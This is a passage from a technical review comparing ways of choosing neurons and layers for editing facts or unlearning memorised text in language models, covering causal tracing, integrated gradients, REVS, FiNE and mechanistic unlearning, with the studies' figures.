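They criticise ROME on similar grounds. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". The first test is rather demanding, since Rome could still be Italy's capital after the edit, but the second shows a failure on a near-synonym.

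The same search also found a grammar neuron, which shows that it finds whatever influences the answer, but doesn't prove that fact neurons are grammar neurons. The fall in "scattered" shows how choosing neurons this way can cause side effects.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) raises a similar objection after applying integrated gradients to the last layer of GPT-2 Small on 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt came from the same set of 27, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by eight percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons direct the output rather than store facts.

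The rise is puzzling because a positive integrated-gradient score should mean that zeroing the neuron lowers the probability. Interactions among the 20 neurons or errors in the approximation could explain it. The experiment also covers only the last layer of one small model, and that layer may be unusual.

The best reply comes from a different kind of score. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond consistently to one person or place, whatever the prompt says about it. They express each activation as z, its distance from the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts, in standard deviations. They then rank neurons by

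S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

over prompts about the same entity. In Qwen2.5 7B, the neuron they found for Barack Obama stayed the same under most misspellings and variants of his name. Acronyms, such as those for the FBI, and translations of "Paris" gave similar results. This is hard to explain if the neurons respond only to particular words.

Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 cut a score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppressing the entity's neuron was similarly selective for 131 of 200 entities. Yona and colleagues also replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the entity's neuron there. The right answer was then among the model's top five tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron instead.

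These figures are somewhat optimistic because they cover only questions the model could already answer, and the strength was tuned for each entity. The effects were also weaker in the other six models.

Yona and colleagues' result shows that a neuron can represent something more general than a string of words, which Niu and colleagues had questioned. It doesn't support the claim about knowledge neurons, because Yona and colleagues chose neurons by their firing pattern rather than their contribution, and these neurons represent people and places rather than single facts. Editing one to change Obama's birthplace could also affect answers about his wife, much as ROME damages other facts about the same subject.

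FiNE also partly answers the objection, because its high success rate suggests that knowledge-neuron edits were unreliable largely because the updates were crude. But editing random neurons in Llama 3 with the same update succeeded 100% of the time, so success isn't evidence that the chosen neurons held the fact. The gain on aliases is better evidence that the chosen neurons respond to more than exact wording.

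FiNE's edits did not spread to logically related facts. In Llama 3, the score on such facts was 21.7% before editing and 22.4% after. On questions that require reasoning from the new fact, the score rose from 22.8% to 38.3%. The neurons therefore support more than a fixed phrase, but not all the consequences of a fact.

### Whether high scores go with selective firing

A high contribution score could still predict locality indirectly if neurons that contribute strongly to an answer tend to activate only weakly on unrelated prompts. Training might produce this correlation, because a neuron that strongly promoted "Paris" on every prompt would cause many errors.

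Dai and colleagues report some evidence for this in BERT. The table shows average activation on different kinds of web text, with the answer masked in the first column.

| Neurons chosen by | Text with subject and answer | Text with subject only | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.485 | 0.019 | −0.018 |
| Activation size | 2.472 | 2.312 | 2.244 |

Neurons chosen by activation size were almost as active on random text as on the fact, so editing them would affect nearly everything the model does. Those chosen by integrated gradients were much more selective. However, an average activation near zero can result from positive and negative activations cancelling out, and random text rarely mentions closely related subjects such as the Louvre.

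A 2025 profile of all 239,616 neurons in Gemma 2 2B had more mixed results. It used a variant of activation times gradient that replaced the activation with the difference between a neuron's activations on two similar prompts, such as one about the state containing Dallas and one about the state containing San Francisco. The gradient measured the neuron's effect on the choice between the two answers.

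Top-ranked neurons had sharper peaks than neurons overall. Their highest activation within a prompt averaged 7.95 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 4.13 for all neurons. They were also active on slightly more tokens (12.1% compared with 9.5%). In Oskin's model, sharper peaks were associated with better locality and activity on more tokens with worse locality, so these two differences lead to opposite predictions about the top-ranked neurons' locality.

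The ranking also partly explains the sharper peaks, because a neuron with a large peak can more easily differ between two prompts. The top-ranked neurons varied widely too (standard deviation 11.62), so a few extreme neurons may account for much of the average. The profile was exploratory and took about 20 hours of work, and its tests changed activations at run time without measuring side effects on unrelated text.

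An editor can compute each shortlisted neuron's activation ratio on neighbouring facts and ordinary text instead of relying on such a link.

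## Experiments that keep the edit fixed and change how neurons are chosen

FiNE changes facts far more reliably than the knowledge-neuron method, but the two methods differ in both how they choose neurons and how they edit them. A fairer test of a signal changes only how the neurons are chosen and keeps the model, test items and editing rule the same, so any difference in the outcome comes from that choice. Pan and colleagues ran one such test by applying FiNE's update to random neurons. Other studies have compared several signals in the same way.

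This design can still mislead, because a signal may happen to pick the neurons that a particular edit changes most and would lose that advantage with a different edit. The same editing rule can also affect one set of neurons strongly and another weakly, and weak edits tend to look local because they change little overall.

### Deleting memorised email addresses

REVS, the method for making a model forget memorised text, comes with a direct comparison of selection rules. Its edit lowers the target token's score in a write vector w to a value ℓ:

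w_new = U⁺v, where v = Uw except that v_t = ℓ

The unembedding U has no exact inverse, so the method uses an approximation, U⁺, and the token usually misses the intended rank on the first attempt. Ashuach and colleagues therefore start with ℓ = −10 and adjust it until the token ranks near 37,500 of the 50,400 in GPT-J's vocabulary. They do this only for the two rarest tokens of each address.

The method first finds the layers whose output ranks a given token highly. In each of these layers, it takes the 100 neurons most active on the prompt. It edits these one at a time, starting with the neuron whose write vector ranks the token highest, and stops when the token's rank in the layer's output is low enough or it has edited 30 neurons.

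They then replaced this two-step rule with simpler ones and tested each on email addresses GPT-J had memorised. The unlearning score is the harmonic mean of efficacy (how far the token drops out of the model's top 100 predictions) and specificity (the share of other memorised addresses the model still reproduces). The resistance score combines the results of three attacks that try to recover the erased tokens, for example by reading the model's intermediate layers.

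| Neurons chosen by | Unlearning score | Resistance score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 22.4 | 29.2 |
| Activation | 68.8 | 81.8 |
| Gradient | 71.1 | 78.2 |
| Activation, then projection | 75.2 | 84.2 |

Projection does badly alone but improves the result as a second filter. The reason is that the edit changes the token's logit by

a(ℓ − u_t · w)

where a is the neuron's activation on the prompt and u_t · w is the token's old score in the write vector. Suppose the edit lowers that score to −5. If a neuron strongly promotes the token, with a score of 5, but has an activation of only 0.01, the edit lowers the logit by 0.1. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a score of 1, the edit lowers it by 12. A search by projection alone will find many neurons that promote a rare word fragment but are nearly silent on this prompt. Among neurons that are already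 active, however, projection separates those that promote the token from those that don't. At the same activation of 2, a neuron with an old score of −4 would lower the logit by only 2.

The combined rule beat gradients by only four points, on one model, one dataset and one random data split, which Ashuach and colleagues had also used to tune their settings. Across six other splits, the full method's score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the order of the top three rules could change in a repeat. The choice of tokens to erase mattered more than the choice among these three rules. Erasing each address's most frequent tokens instead of its rarest cut the score from 75.2 to 55.6.

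The edit also gives projection an advantage, because it has the largest effect where the token's old score was high. That score matters much less when an edit inserts a new answer, so the second filter might not help for such an edit.

Locality is hard to judge from the combined scores. With the two-step rule, efficacy was 96.1% and specificity 61.8%, so the model lost nearly four in ten of the addresses it should have kept. Ashuach and colleagues don't report this breakdown for the other rules. Edits to random neurons probably scored zero because they did nothing, since an unedited model also scores zero on both measures. Choosing neurons by activation alone gave better resistance to attacks than using gradients, but a lower unlearning score. It may have erased more of the target addresses and also damaged more of the others.

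Good selection could not rescue a crude edit. When Ashuach and colleagues zeroed the selected neurons instead of lowering the token's rank, zeroing five gave an efficacy of 73.8% but left none of the other addresses intact. Zeroing one left 31.9% intact but had an efficacy of only 6.8%. In the main experiments, REVS averaged 97.2% efficacy and 69.0% specificity on the same task. (The REVS row printed beside the zeroing results seems to contain its resistance figures under the wrong headings.)

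### Planted sentences and deleted passages

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, compared five ways of finding the neurons behind a memorised passage. Three were activation, integrated gradients and zeroing each neuron in turn. The other two, called Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from network pruning, which removes unneeded parts of a model. Hard Concrete gives every neuron an adjustable mask and trains all the masks together to minimise

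loss on the passage + λ · (penalty for neurons left on)

The neurons that stay on are the ones the model needs to reproduce the passage.

In their first test, Chang and colleagues planted sentences in known neurons. The sentences were definitions of things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, which the models had not seen in training. For each sentence, they picked 0.1% or 1% of the write vectors at random and trained only those until the model could recite it. They then measured recall, the share of the chosen neurons that each method found.

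All five methods did much better than chance, and the two pruning methods did best. When 0.1% of the write vectors were planted and Hard Concrete could select 0.5% of the neurons in each layer, it found more than 80% of the planted vectors in three of the four models. Random selection would find about 0.5% of them. The true recall may be higher, since the model may not have used every write vector it was allowed to change.

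The second test, unlike the planted test, measures side effects. Chang and colleagues took passages that the models had memorised during ordinary training, including web addresses, poems and mailing addresses. They zeroed the neurons selected for one passage, then measured how many of that passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly and how well it could still reproduce the other passages. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for Pythia 6.9B.

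| Neurons chosen by | Target, 0.1% zeroed | Other passages, 0.1% zeroed | Target, 0.5% zeroed | Other passages, 0.5% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −29.2 | −3.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | −24.1 | −4.2 | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | −16.9 | −2.3 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activation | −11.5 | −2.5 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random choice | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

For a given number of neurons, integrated gradients did the least damage to other passages among the five methods. But it also erased less of the target than the pruning methods did, so part of the difference may reflect a weaker edit. Comparing results across the two settings roughly corrects for this. Hard Concrete erased 29.2 points of the target and 3.8 points of other passages. Integrated gradients took five times as many neurons to erase a similar 32.3 points of the target, and it erased 4.9 points of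 other passages. Activation erased 26.8 and 8.1 points, respectively.

In Pythia 2.8B, integrated gradients did better than Hard Concrete on this comparison (30.3 points erased and 2.1 lost, versus 29.0 erased and 3.7 lost). The two were close in GPT-2 XL. Choosing neurons by activation gave the least local edits in all three models. That fits the activation ratio derived earlier, because a neuron's activation on the target does not measure its activation elsewhere.

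The damage hardly showed up in perplexity on ordinary text. In Pythia 6.9B, editing the neurons selected by Hard Concrete lowered scores on the other passages by 14.7 points but raised perplexity on random text by only 0.52.

Ranking neurons by the effect of zeroing each one alone did not give the best groups. In Pythia 2.8B, zeroing the top 0.5% of neurons from this ranking erased 25.9 points of the target, compared with 53.2 for Hard Concrete. If two neurons duplicate each other, zeroing either one alone has little effect, so both get low scores. The pruning methods can avoid this because they adjust all the masks together.

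Zeroing the same number of neurons across many layers also erased more than zeroing them all in one layer. The exception in GPT-2 XL was the first layer tested, where zeroing neurons also badly damaged the other passages.

Zeroing neurons often damaged the model's memory of related text. Zeroing the neurons for one mailing address made the model forget other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues suggest that Hard Concrete may have failed to find the neurons specific to the passage, or that the model may use the same neurons for all the related passages. If the second explanation is right, no signal can find a set of neurons that is specific to one passage.

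*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) supports the second explanation. It used training to control how much structure the knowledge to forget shared with the knowledge to keep, and found that more sharing led to more collateral damage. If every selection rule harms the same neighbours, an editor should therefore consider changing the edit, for example by adding those neighbours to the training objective, as TNF-DA does.

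### Unlearning with known and unknown locations

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so researchers can't check a selection rule against the true location. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that treating one attribution score as the truth would be circular, since other methods would then score well by agreeing with it. They planted the details of invented people in models with one and seven billion weights. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They designated three groups to be forgotten and three to be kept.

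This study extends the planted test of Chang and colleagues. It mixes the planted details with general training text, which keeps the model's other abilities largely intact, and assigns individual weights instead of whole neurons. It also tests unlearning as well as the search for the right location.

Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted a simple gradient method to the correct weights, it erased the details thoroughly and resisted the attacks better. This is good evidence that location can matter. But the design made the task easier than in practice, because the details to forget and the details to keep were assigned to separate weights. The experimenters also knew the correct location from their own records, so the result gives an upper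 limit on what a signal could achieve and doesn't show that any current signal reaches it.

Results are mixed for knowledge that experimenters did not plant. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions worked as well as changing regions picked by a localisation method. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), however, found that the choice of layers mattered when it applied the same unlearning objective to equally large sets of layers in models that process both images and text. Only editing the feed-forward blocks that ranked highest in a causal test combined substantial forgetting with good retention. Editing middle-ranked blocks caused too little forgetting, while editing the lowest-ranked or random layers caused forgetting only as the model also lost knowledge it should have kept.

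The results may conflict partly because the experiments measure different things. A large enough change almost anywhere can make a model forget, so random layers would look as good as well-chosen ones in a test of forgetting alone. The second study's result also concerns whole layers and doesn't show that choosing particular neurons within them would help.

### Information that units contain and information that the model uses

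A signal can also fail because it detects information that the model has but doesn't use. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed this early on in M-BERT, a multilingual model. Its units are the 768 coordinates of a word's hidden state, not feed-forward neurons.

Three methods ranked the units by how well each unit indicated a grammatical property such as tense. Two used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read the property from the hidden state. The first ranked units by the weights of a linear probe, and the second repeatedly added whichever unit most improved a probe that assumes bell-shaped distributions. The third used no probe, only the difference between a unit's average values for, say, present and past tense.

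To test whether the model used the selected units, they shifted each one towards the other value of the property:

h_i ← h_i + α_i (q′_i − q_i)

Here q_i and q′_i are the unit's averages for the old and new values. The strength α_i falls from 8 for the top-ranked unit to 0 for the lowest-ranked one selected. An edit counted as successful if it changed only the property, for example by turning "makes" into "made" rather than "prepared".

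The bell-curve probe gave the best ranking for reading a property from a few units, but editing the units it chose had the lowest or joint lowest success rate in eight of the nine main comparisons. Ranking by the difference in averages was usually the worst for reading, but it had the highest editing success rate in five of the nine. It also never needed more units than the other rankings before adding units stopped helping.

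However, the third ranking selects units by the difference in averages, which is also the amount by which the edit moves each unit. It therefore picks the units that the edit moves furthest, so its success doesn't prove that the model uses them more. The contrast between the two probe rankings is better evidence that readable information need not be useful for editing, because neither ranks units by how far the edit moves them.

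The simple ranking was not especially local either. Editing 50 units for Spanish gender left 49% of all predictions wrong: 37% had the gender changed and the word kept, as intended, and the other 12% were unwanted errors. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that this ranking also tends to pick units that the model uses for other properties.

When the same 50 units were zeroed instead, only 1% of predictions were wrong and none had the intended change. In most cases, about 400 of the 768 units in an early layer could be zeroed without affecting the output. A zeroing test alone would have suggested that the 50 units were unimportant, although shifting them had a large effect.

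### How the number of neurons affects the comparison

Antverg and Belinkov also found that once they had edited the relevant neurons, editing more caused unrelated errors without producing more successful changes. Two signals can therefore seem to differ only because one study edited 10 neurons and another edited 50.

In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of the number of neurons edited, using two models that take images and text. They ranked neurons by direct logit contribution, as FiNE does, then trained an addition to each selected write vector. They selected one set of neurons for questions that name the subject in text and another for questions that show it in an image. The table gives results for questions with both a name and an image. Success is the percentage of correct new answers. Locality is the similarity between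 the model's outputs on unrelated questions before and after the edit, so higher is better.

| Neurons per set | InstructBLIP, success | InstructBLIP, locality | LLaVA, success | LLaVA, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 95.8 | 37.0 |
| 20 | 84.9 | 45.0 | 91.8 | 49.8 |
| 30 | 98.1 | 39.9 | 93.2 | 52.3 |
| 40 | 99.1 | 43.5 | 97.7 | 49.8 |
| 50 | 87.3 | 50.7 | 95.9 | 42.1 |

The selection rule is the same in every row, but locality varies by 25 points in InstructBLIP and 15 in LLaVA. If two studies used different signals and also edited different numbers of neurons, a difference of that size could be wrongly credited to the signals.

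Fu and colleagues conclude that editing more neurons improves success but reduces locality. InstructBLIP roughly follows this pattern up to 30 neurons. Its locality is best with 10 neurons, but a third of those edits fail, so some of that locality probably reflects weak edits. In LLaVA, however, both success and locality were higher with 40 neurons per set than with 10, locality by 13 points. Small differences in the table mean little, because the scores appear to come from only about 100 test cases.

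As the earlier derivation showed, sharing an edit among more neurons can reduce side effects if their stray activity falls on different text. Fu and colleagues stopped training when the loss on the new answer fell below a threshold, so a small group of neurons may have needed larger changes to reach it. Zeroing differs because each additional neuron loses its whole contribution. In Chang and colleagues' deletion test, zeroing 0.5% of neurons instead of 0.1% always did more damage to other passages.

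The prompt used to select neurons also matters. In InstructBLIP, the top 50 neurons for a fact barely overlapped between text-only and image questions (similarity of 0.018). FiNE's edits succeeded in 86.5% of cases when the question included the image and the name, but in only 68.3% when it used text alone. Editing the text and image neurons together improved average performance over editing only the neurons found with both inputs, but changed more neurons and tended to reduce locality.

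A neuron can score highly and still be unsuitable for editing. In one failed edit, Fu and colleagues wanted the model to classify a bird as a New World warbler. The top neuron for the text question promoted "war", "Ward" and "Walker", apparently because "warbler" begins with the same letters. The edit left other answers largely unchanged but didn't reliably teach the model the fact.

A fair comparison would test each signal at matched efficacy with several neuron counts. This would show whether a signal finds better neurons or only works well at the count used in its original paper.

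## Causal tests and the choice of layer

Most methods for editing facts select a layer before selecting anything inside it. ROME and MEMIT took their default layers from causal tracing, an experiment that damages a model's computation and measures how well restoring one part recovers the answer. Tracing is a poor predictor of which layer to edit, although it gives a reasonable picture of how a fact passes through the model. Choosing layers based on a known mechanism has worked better, mostly because the edits are more likely to work on new kinds of question.

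### How causal tracing works

Tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the researcher saves the hidden state at every layer and token position.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but overwrites one hidden state with its clean value, then lets the remaining layers run as usual.

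The score is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

(P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

In an example from Hase and colleagues, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noised run. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.462, the score would be 0.5. Repeating this restoration for every layer and token produces a map of where the answer can be recovered.

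Restoring a single feed-forward layer has too little effect to recover the answer, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers together, often five or ten. This makes it harder to tell which layers matter and can shift where the measured effect peaks. A ten-layer window around layer 5 restores layers 1 to 10, while one around layer 1 restores only layers 1 to 5, so wide windows bias the results towards layer 5 over the layers before it.

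Averages over many facts show strong effects in two regions. The first consists of early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject, and the second consists mainly of upper attention layers at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found both regions in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama, restoring the early region recovered 65% to 86% of the lost probability, depending on how confident the model was.

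The early region therefore looked like a good place to edit. If its clean outputs are enough to restore "Seattle", the weights that produce them seem to hold the fact, and changing those weights should change the fact. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J for this reason, and its edits succeed. *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to pick a block of neighbouring layers in each of six models.

### Tracing and edit success, fact by fact

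Meng and colleagues compared tracing results with editing results only as averages across facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether an edit to a particular fact works better at the layers where tracing locates that fact.

The researchers took a tenth of Meng and colleagues' CounterFact benchmark and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J's layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, including layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. For each fact, the researchers applied ROME separately at nine of the 28 layers and recorded the graded success score described at the start. They traced with a five-layer window and compared each edit's success score with the highest tracing score at any token in the same layer.

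As described earlier, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and tracing added almost nothing. On its own, tracing explained 1.6%. Results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for a different causal test that zeroes hidden states instead of restoring them. They were also similar for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where one would most expect tracing to help.

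ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so the 94.7% probably reflects mostly the contrast between that layer and the rest. Average success varied little among the other layers, which leaves little for any signal to explain there.

The result doesn't depend only on this ceiling, though. The layer explained 27.9% of the variation in ROME's scores for success on paraphrases, so much of the variation was left to explain, but tracing added only 2.4 percentage points.

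Locality was even harder to predict. Hase and colleagues measured how much a ROME edit changed the new answer's probability for neighbouring subjects. The layer alone explained 1.1% of the variation, and adding tracing raised this to 1.5%.

Tracing can also give different layers for the same fact when the prompt is worded differently. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 when the prompt said that the Eiffel Tower "is in the middle of" the city. The layer was 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and 20 for a prompt that called the tower the city's most iconic structure. An edit should work for all three wordings, so these results don't give the editor a clear choice of layer.

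Some of the variation may be real. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in GPT-J, formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, while examples had theirs in layers 13 to 15. Its method edits the two groups of layers separately.

### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

Inserting a false answer differs from tracing in several ways, so Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks. In their example, the original fact is that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. They edited this fact with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning, one on a single layer and one on five. The table gives the range across these four methods for the layer and the largest gain from adding tracing.

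| Task | Aim of the edit | Variation explained by layer | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | answer "Sweden" | 68–95% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | give the answer the model gave under noise | 7–75% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | make "Spain" less likely | 64–93% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | make "Spain" more likely | 38–91% | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | answer "Spain" although the subject is noisy | 35–70% | 3.2 points |

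The small gain for erasure is surprising, because knowing where a model stores a fact should help with removing it. Only fact forcing showed a somewhat stronger relationship, and only with fine-tuning. This task closely resembles tracing, since both use the same noisy input and involve raising the probability of the true answer. Amplification has the same aim but uses a clean input, and it showed a weaker relationship, which suggests that the noisy input made the difference.

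Fact forcing has little practical use, because nobody wants to edit a model for prompts with random noise in them. Even for fact forcing, always picking an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

### Why restoring and overwriting favour different layers

Restoring a state puts back the signal that the model normally produces there. An edit can add a signal of a different size and direction. A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, shows why the two can favour different layers. Let m be a layer's feed-forward output and g the slope of an answer's log-probability with respect to that output. For small changes,

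effect of restoring ≈ g_old · (m_clean − m_noisy)

effect of editing ≈ g_new · Δm

The first expression depends on how much of the old answer's signal the noise removed at this layer, but the second doesn't contain that signal. If the editor limits the change Δm to length r, the best possible effect is r times the length of g_new.

Suppose the noise shifts the output of layer X by 4 units and the output of layer Y by 0.5 units, and each unit changes the answer's score by 0.5 at X and by 2 at Y. Restoring the clean output then raises the score by 2 at X and by 1 at Y, so tracing ranks X higher. If the effect per unit is the same for the new answer, an edit one unit long raises that answer's score by 0.5 at X and by 2 at Y. The effect per unit can also differ between tracing and editing, because tracing measures it on a noisy input, while an ordinary edit has to work on a clean one.

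Hase and colleagues offer a related explanation. Information builds up across layers in the residual stream, so a strong edit at one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and training happens to use some of them. They find this somewhat puzzling, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones.

Tracing can still be useful for editing despite their results. It helped show that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. Park and Jo tested this in two models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. Editing worked best at the last subject token and much less well at positions after the subject. The best layers for editing overlapped with those found by tracing but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose their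 layers by trying edits.

### One layer for all facts

If the layer matters but tracing a fact doesn't identify it, an editor could look for one layer that suits most facts. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) tested this with a corrected version of ROME. For CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, choosing the best layer for each fact gave 100% success, and using one fixed layer gave 98.7%. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a set of longer texts, where success fell from 89.0% to 82.6%. A layer chosen by causal tracing reached only 68.9%.

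Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues propose a gradient score for each layer L:

score(L) = Σ ∇_L loss(old answer) · ∇_L loss(new answer)

The sum runs over a sample of facts. A layer scores highly when its weights strongly affect both answers and the two gradients point in similar directions. On WikiBio, editing the layer with the highest score reached 74.8% success, better than tracing but below the best fixed layer.

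They also compared this choice with the average of three random layers, on a set of factual questions. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Layer | Success | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | random | 85.4 | 59.2 | 97.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | gradient score | 98.5 | 81.5 | 95.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | random | 95.8 | 81.2 | 98.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | gradient score | 96.3 | 89.9 | 99.3 |
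| Gemma 3 12B | random | 82.0 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | gradient score | 95.4 | 88.0 | 77.4 |

Compared with random layers, a good layer clearly helped an edit succeed and carry over to paraphrases, but locality was slightly lower in two of the three models. The comparison didn't match efficacy, so the random layers may look more local partly because their edits were weaker. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three choices of layers in a multimodal version of Gemma 3: the last three layers, layers from causal tracing, and layers chosen for each input. Overall locality differed by less than one point among the three.

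### The best possible edit at a random site

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found where a model represents something. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this reasoning on truthfulness, using Alpaca-7B and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Wang and Veitch edited attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer that each move information between positions. The model has 1,024 of them.

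Wang and Veitch began with an existing steering method that trains a probe on each attention head to tell truthful answers from false ones and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then adds to each selected head's output a vector pointing from the average false answer towards the average truthful one. Wang and Veitch repeated the steering with 16 random sets of heads. The selected heads did much better on a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, and steering many of the random sets had no noticeable effect.

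The steering vectors, however, came from the same activations as the probes. Heads with poor probes may have done badly because their vectors were noisy, even if a better vector would have worked. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find at each set of heads, using a relative of DPO that raises the probability of truthful answers over false ones. The edit changes the residual stream by

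(a · o) W b

where o contains the outputs of all heads in the layer, W is the matrix that writes them into the stream, and a and b are trained vectors. To restrict the edit to certain heads, they set b to zero for all the others.

At the 16 probed heads, this edit worked about as well as one that could use every head. The same training often worked just as well at the random heads, which weakens the usual inference that a successful edit shows the probed heads encode truthfulness. In a further test of 24 random heads, one at a time, five worked as well as training across all heads, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

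Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that its site encodes the behaviour. The earlier advantage of the probed heads came largely from a weak edit. They kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, so they may play a somewhat special role in how the model ranks given answers.

The experiment restricts only b, which sets what the edit writes, to a single head. The edit can still read every head in the layer through a, which determines when it acts. When an edit changes a neuron's write vector instead, the neuron's existing activation determines when the edit acts. A random neuron may therefore be a worse site than a random head was in this experiment, especially for locality. In FiNE's test on Llama 3, for example, edits to random neurons succeeded but were less local.

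### Choosing layers by a known mechanism

Hase and colleagues tested general causal methods, but Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the kind of localisation matters. They distinguish two stages in how a model recalls a fact. In the lookup stage, earlier feed-forward layers add information about the subject, such as an athlete's sport, to the residual stream. In the extraction stage, later components move this information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer. Tests that measure only the final output may select extraction components, and editing those leaves the information in place for other kinds of question.

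They worked with Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. Their first dataset covers 1,567 athletes from three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's hidden state and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models.

CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so Guo and colleagues first found the components that directly affect the answer, then selected the feed-forward layers that affect it through those components.

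They fine-tuned only the selected parts, with a loss that combined terms for the new answers, the facts to keep and ordinary text. For comparison, they fine-tuned sites chosen by causal tracing, by a faster approximation called attribution patching, and at random, all with about the same number of weights. They also trained all feed-forward layers and the whole model. The table shows the results, in percentages, of making the models forget which athletes play basketball.

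| Weights trained | Basketball facts recalled | Recalled in multiple choice | Other sports facts kept | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

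After edits to components selected by attribution patching, the model never gave the old answer to the original prompt, but it still picked that answer in three quarters of multiple-choice questions. Editing the lookup layers largely avoided this problem. Training the whole model, with no localisation, also did much better than editing the components selected by either output-based tracing method. Lookup layers had a smaller advantage over training the whole model.

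In another task, Guo and colleagues edited models to assign a false sport to 16 or 64 athletes. Models edited at the lookup layers chose the new answer on multiple-choice questions more often than the others, by a margin of more than 40%. To test whether the old facts were still present, they retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information came back after edits at sites chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to lookup layers. Probing showed a similar difference. After the tracing-based edits, the early layers still represented the true sport almost perfectly.

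The relearning result is weaker than it looks from those two figures, because random sites and training the whole model were competitive with lookup layers. On CounterFact, no method recovered more than 7%, which is too little to tell the methods apart. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for lookup layers, causal tracing and the whole model, and reused those rates for the other sites, which may have put some of them at a disadvantage.

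Locality improved less than robustness. Lookup edits caused slightly fewer errors on neighbouring CounterFact items. When Guo and colleagues instead removed a chosen number of weights from each site, they found no significant difference on the neighbouring items. In the table, scores on other sports facts and general knowledge differ by at most two points.

These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. The lookup method selected the same group of early layers for a whole set of facts, much like the advice to always edit an early-to-middle layer. In Gemma 7B, tracing selected later layers instead. Neither study shows which neurons to edit within a good layer.

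### Attribution after an edit

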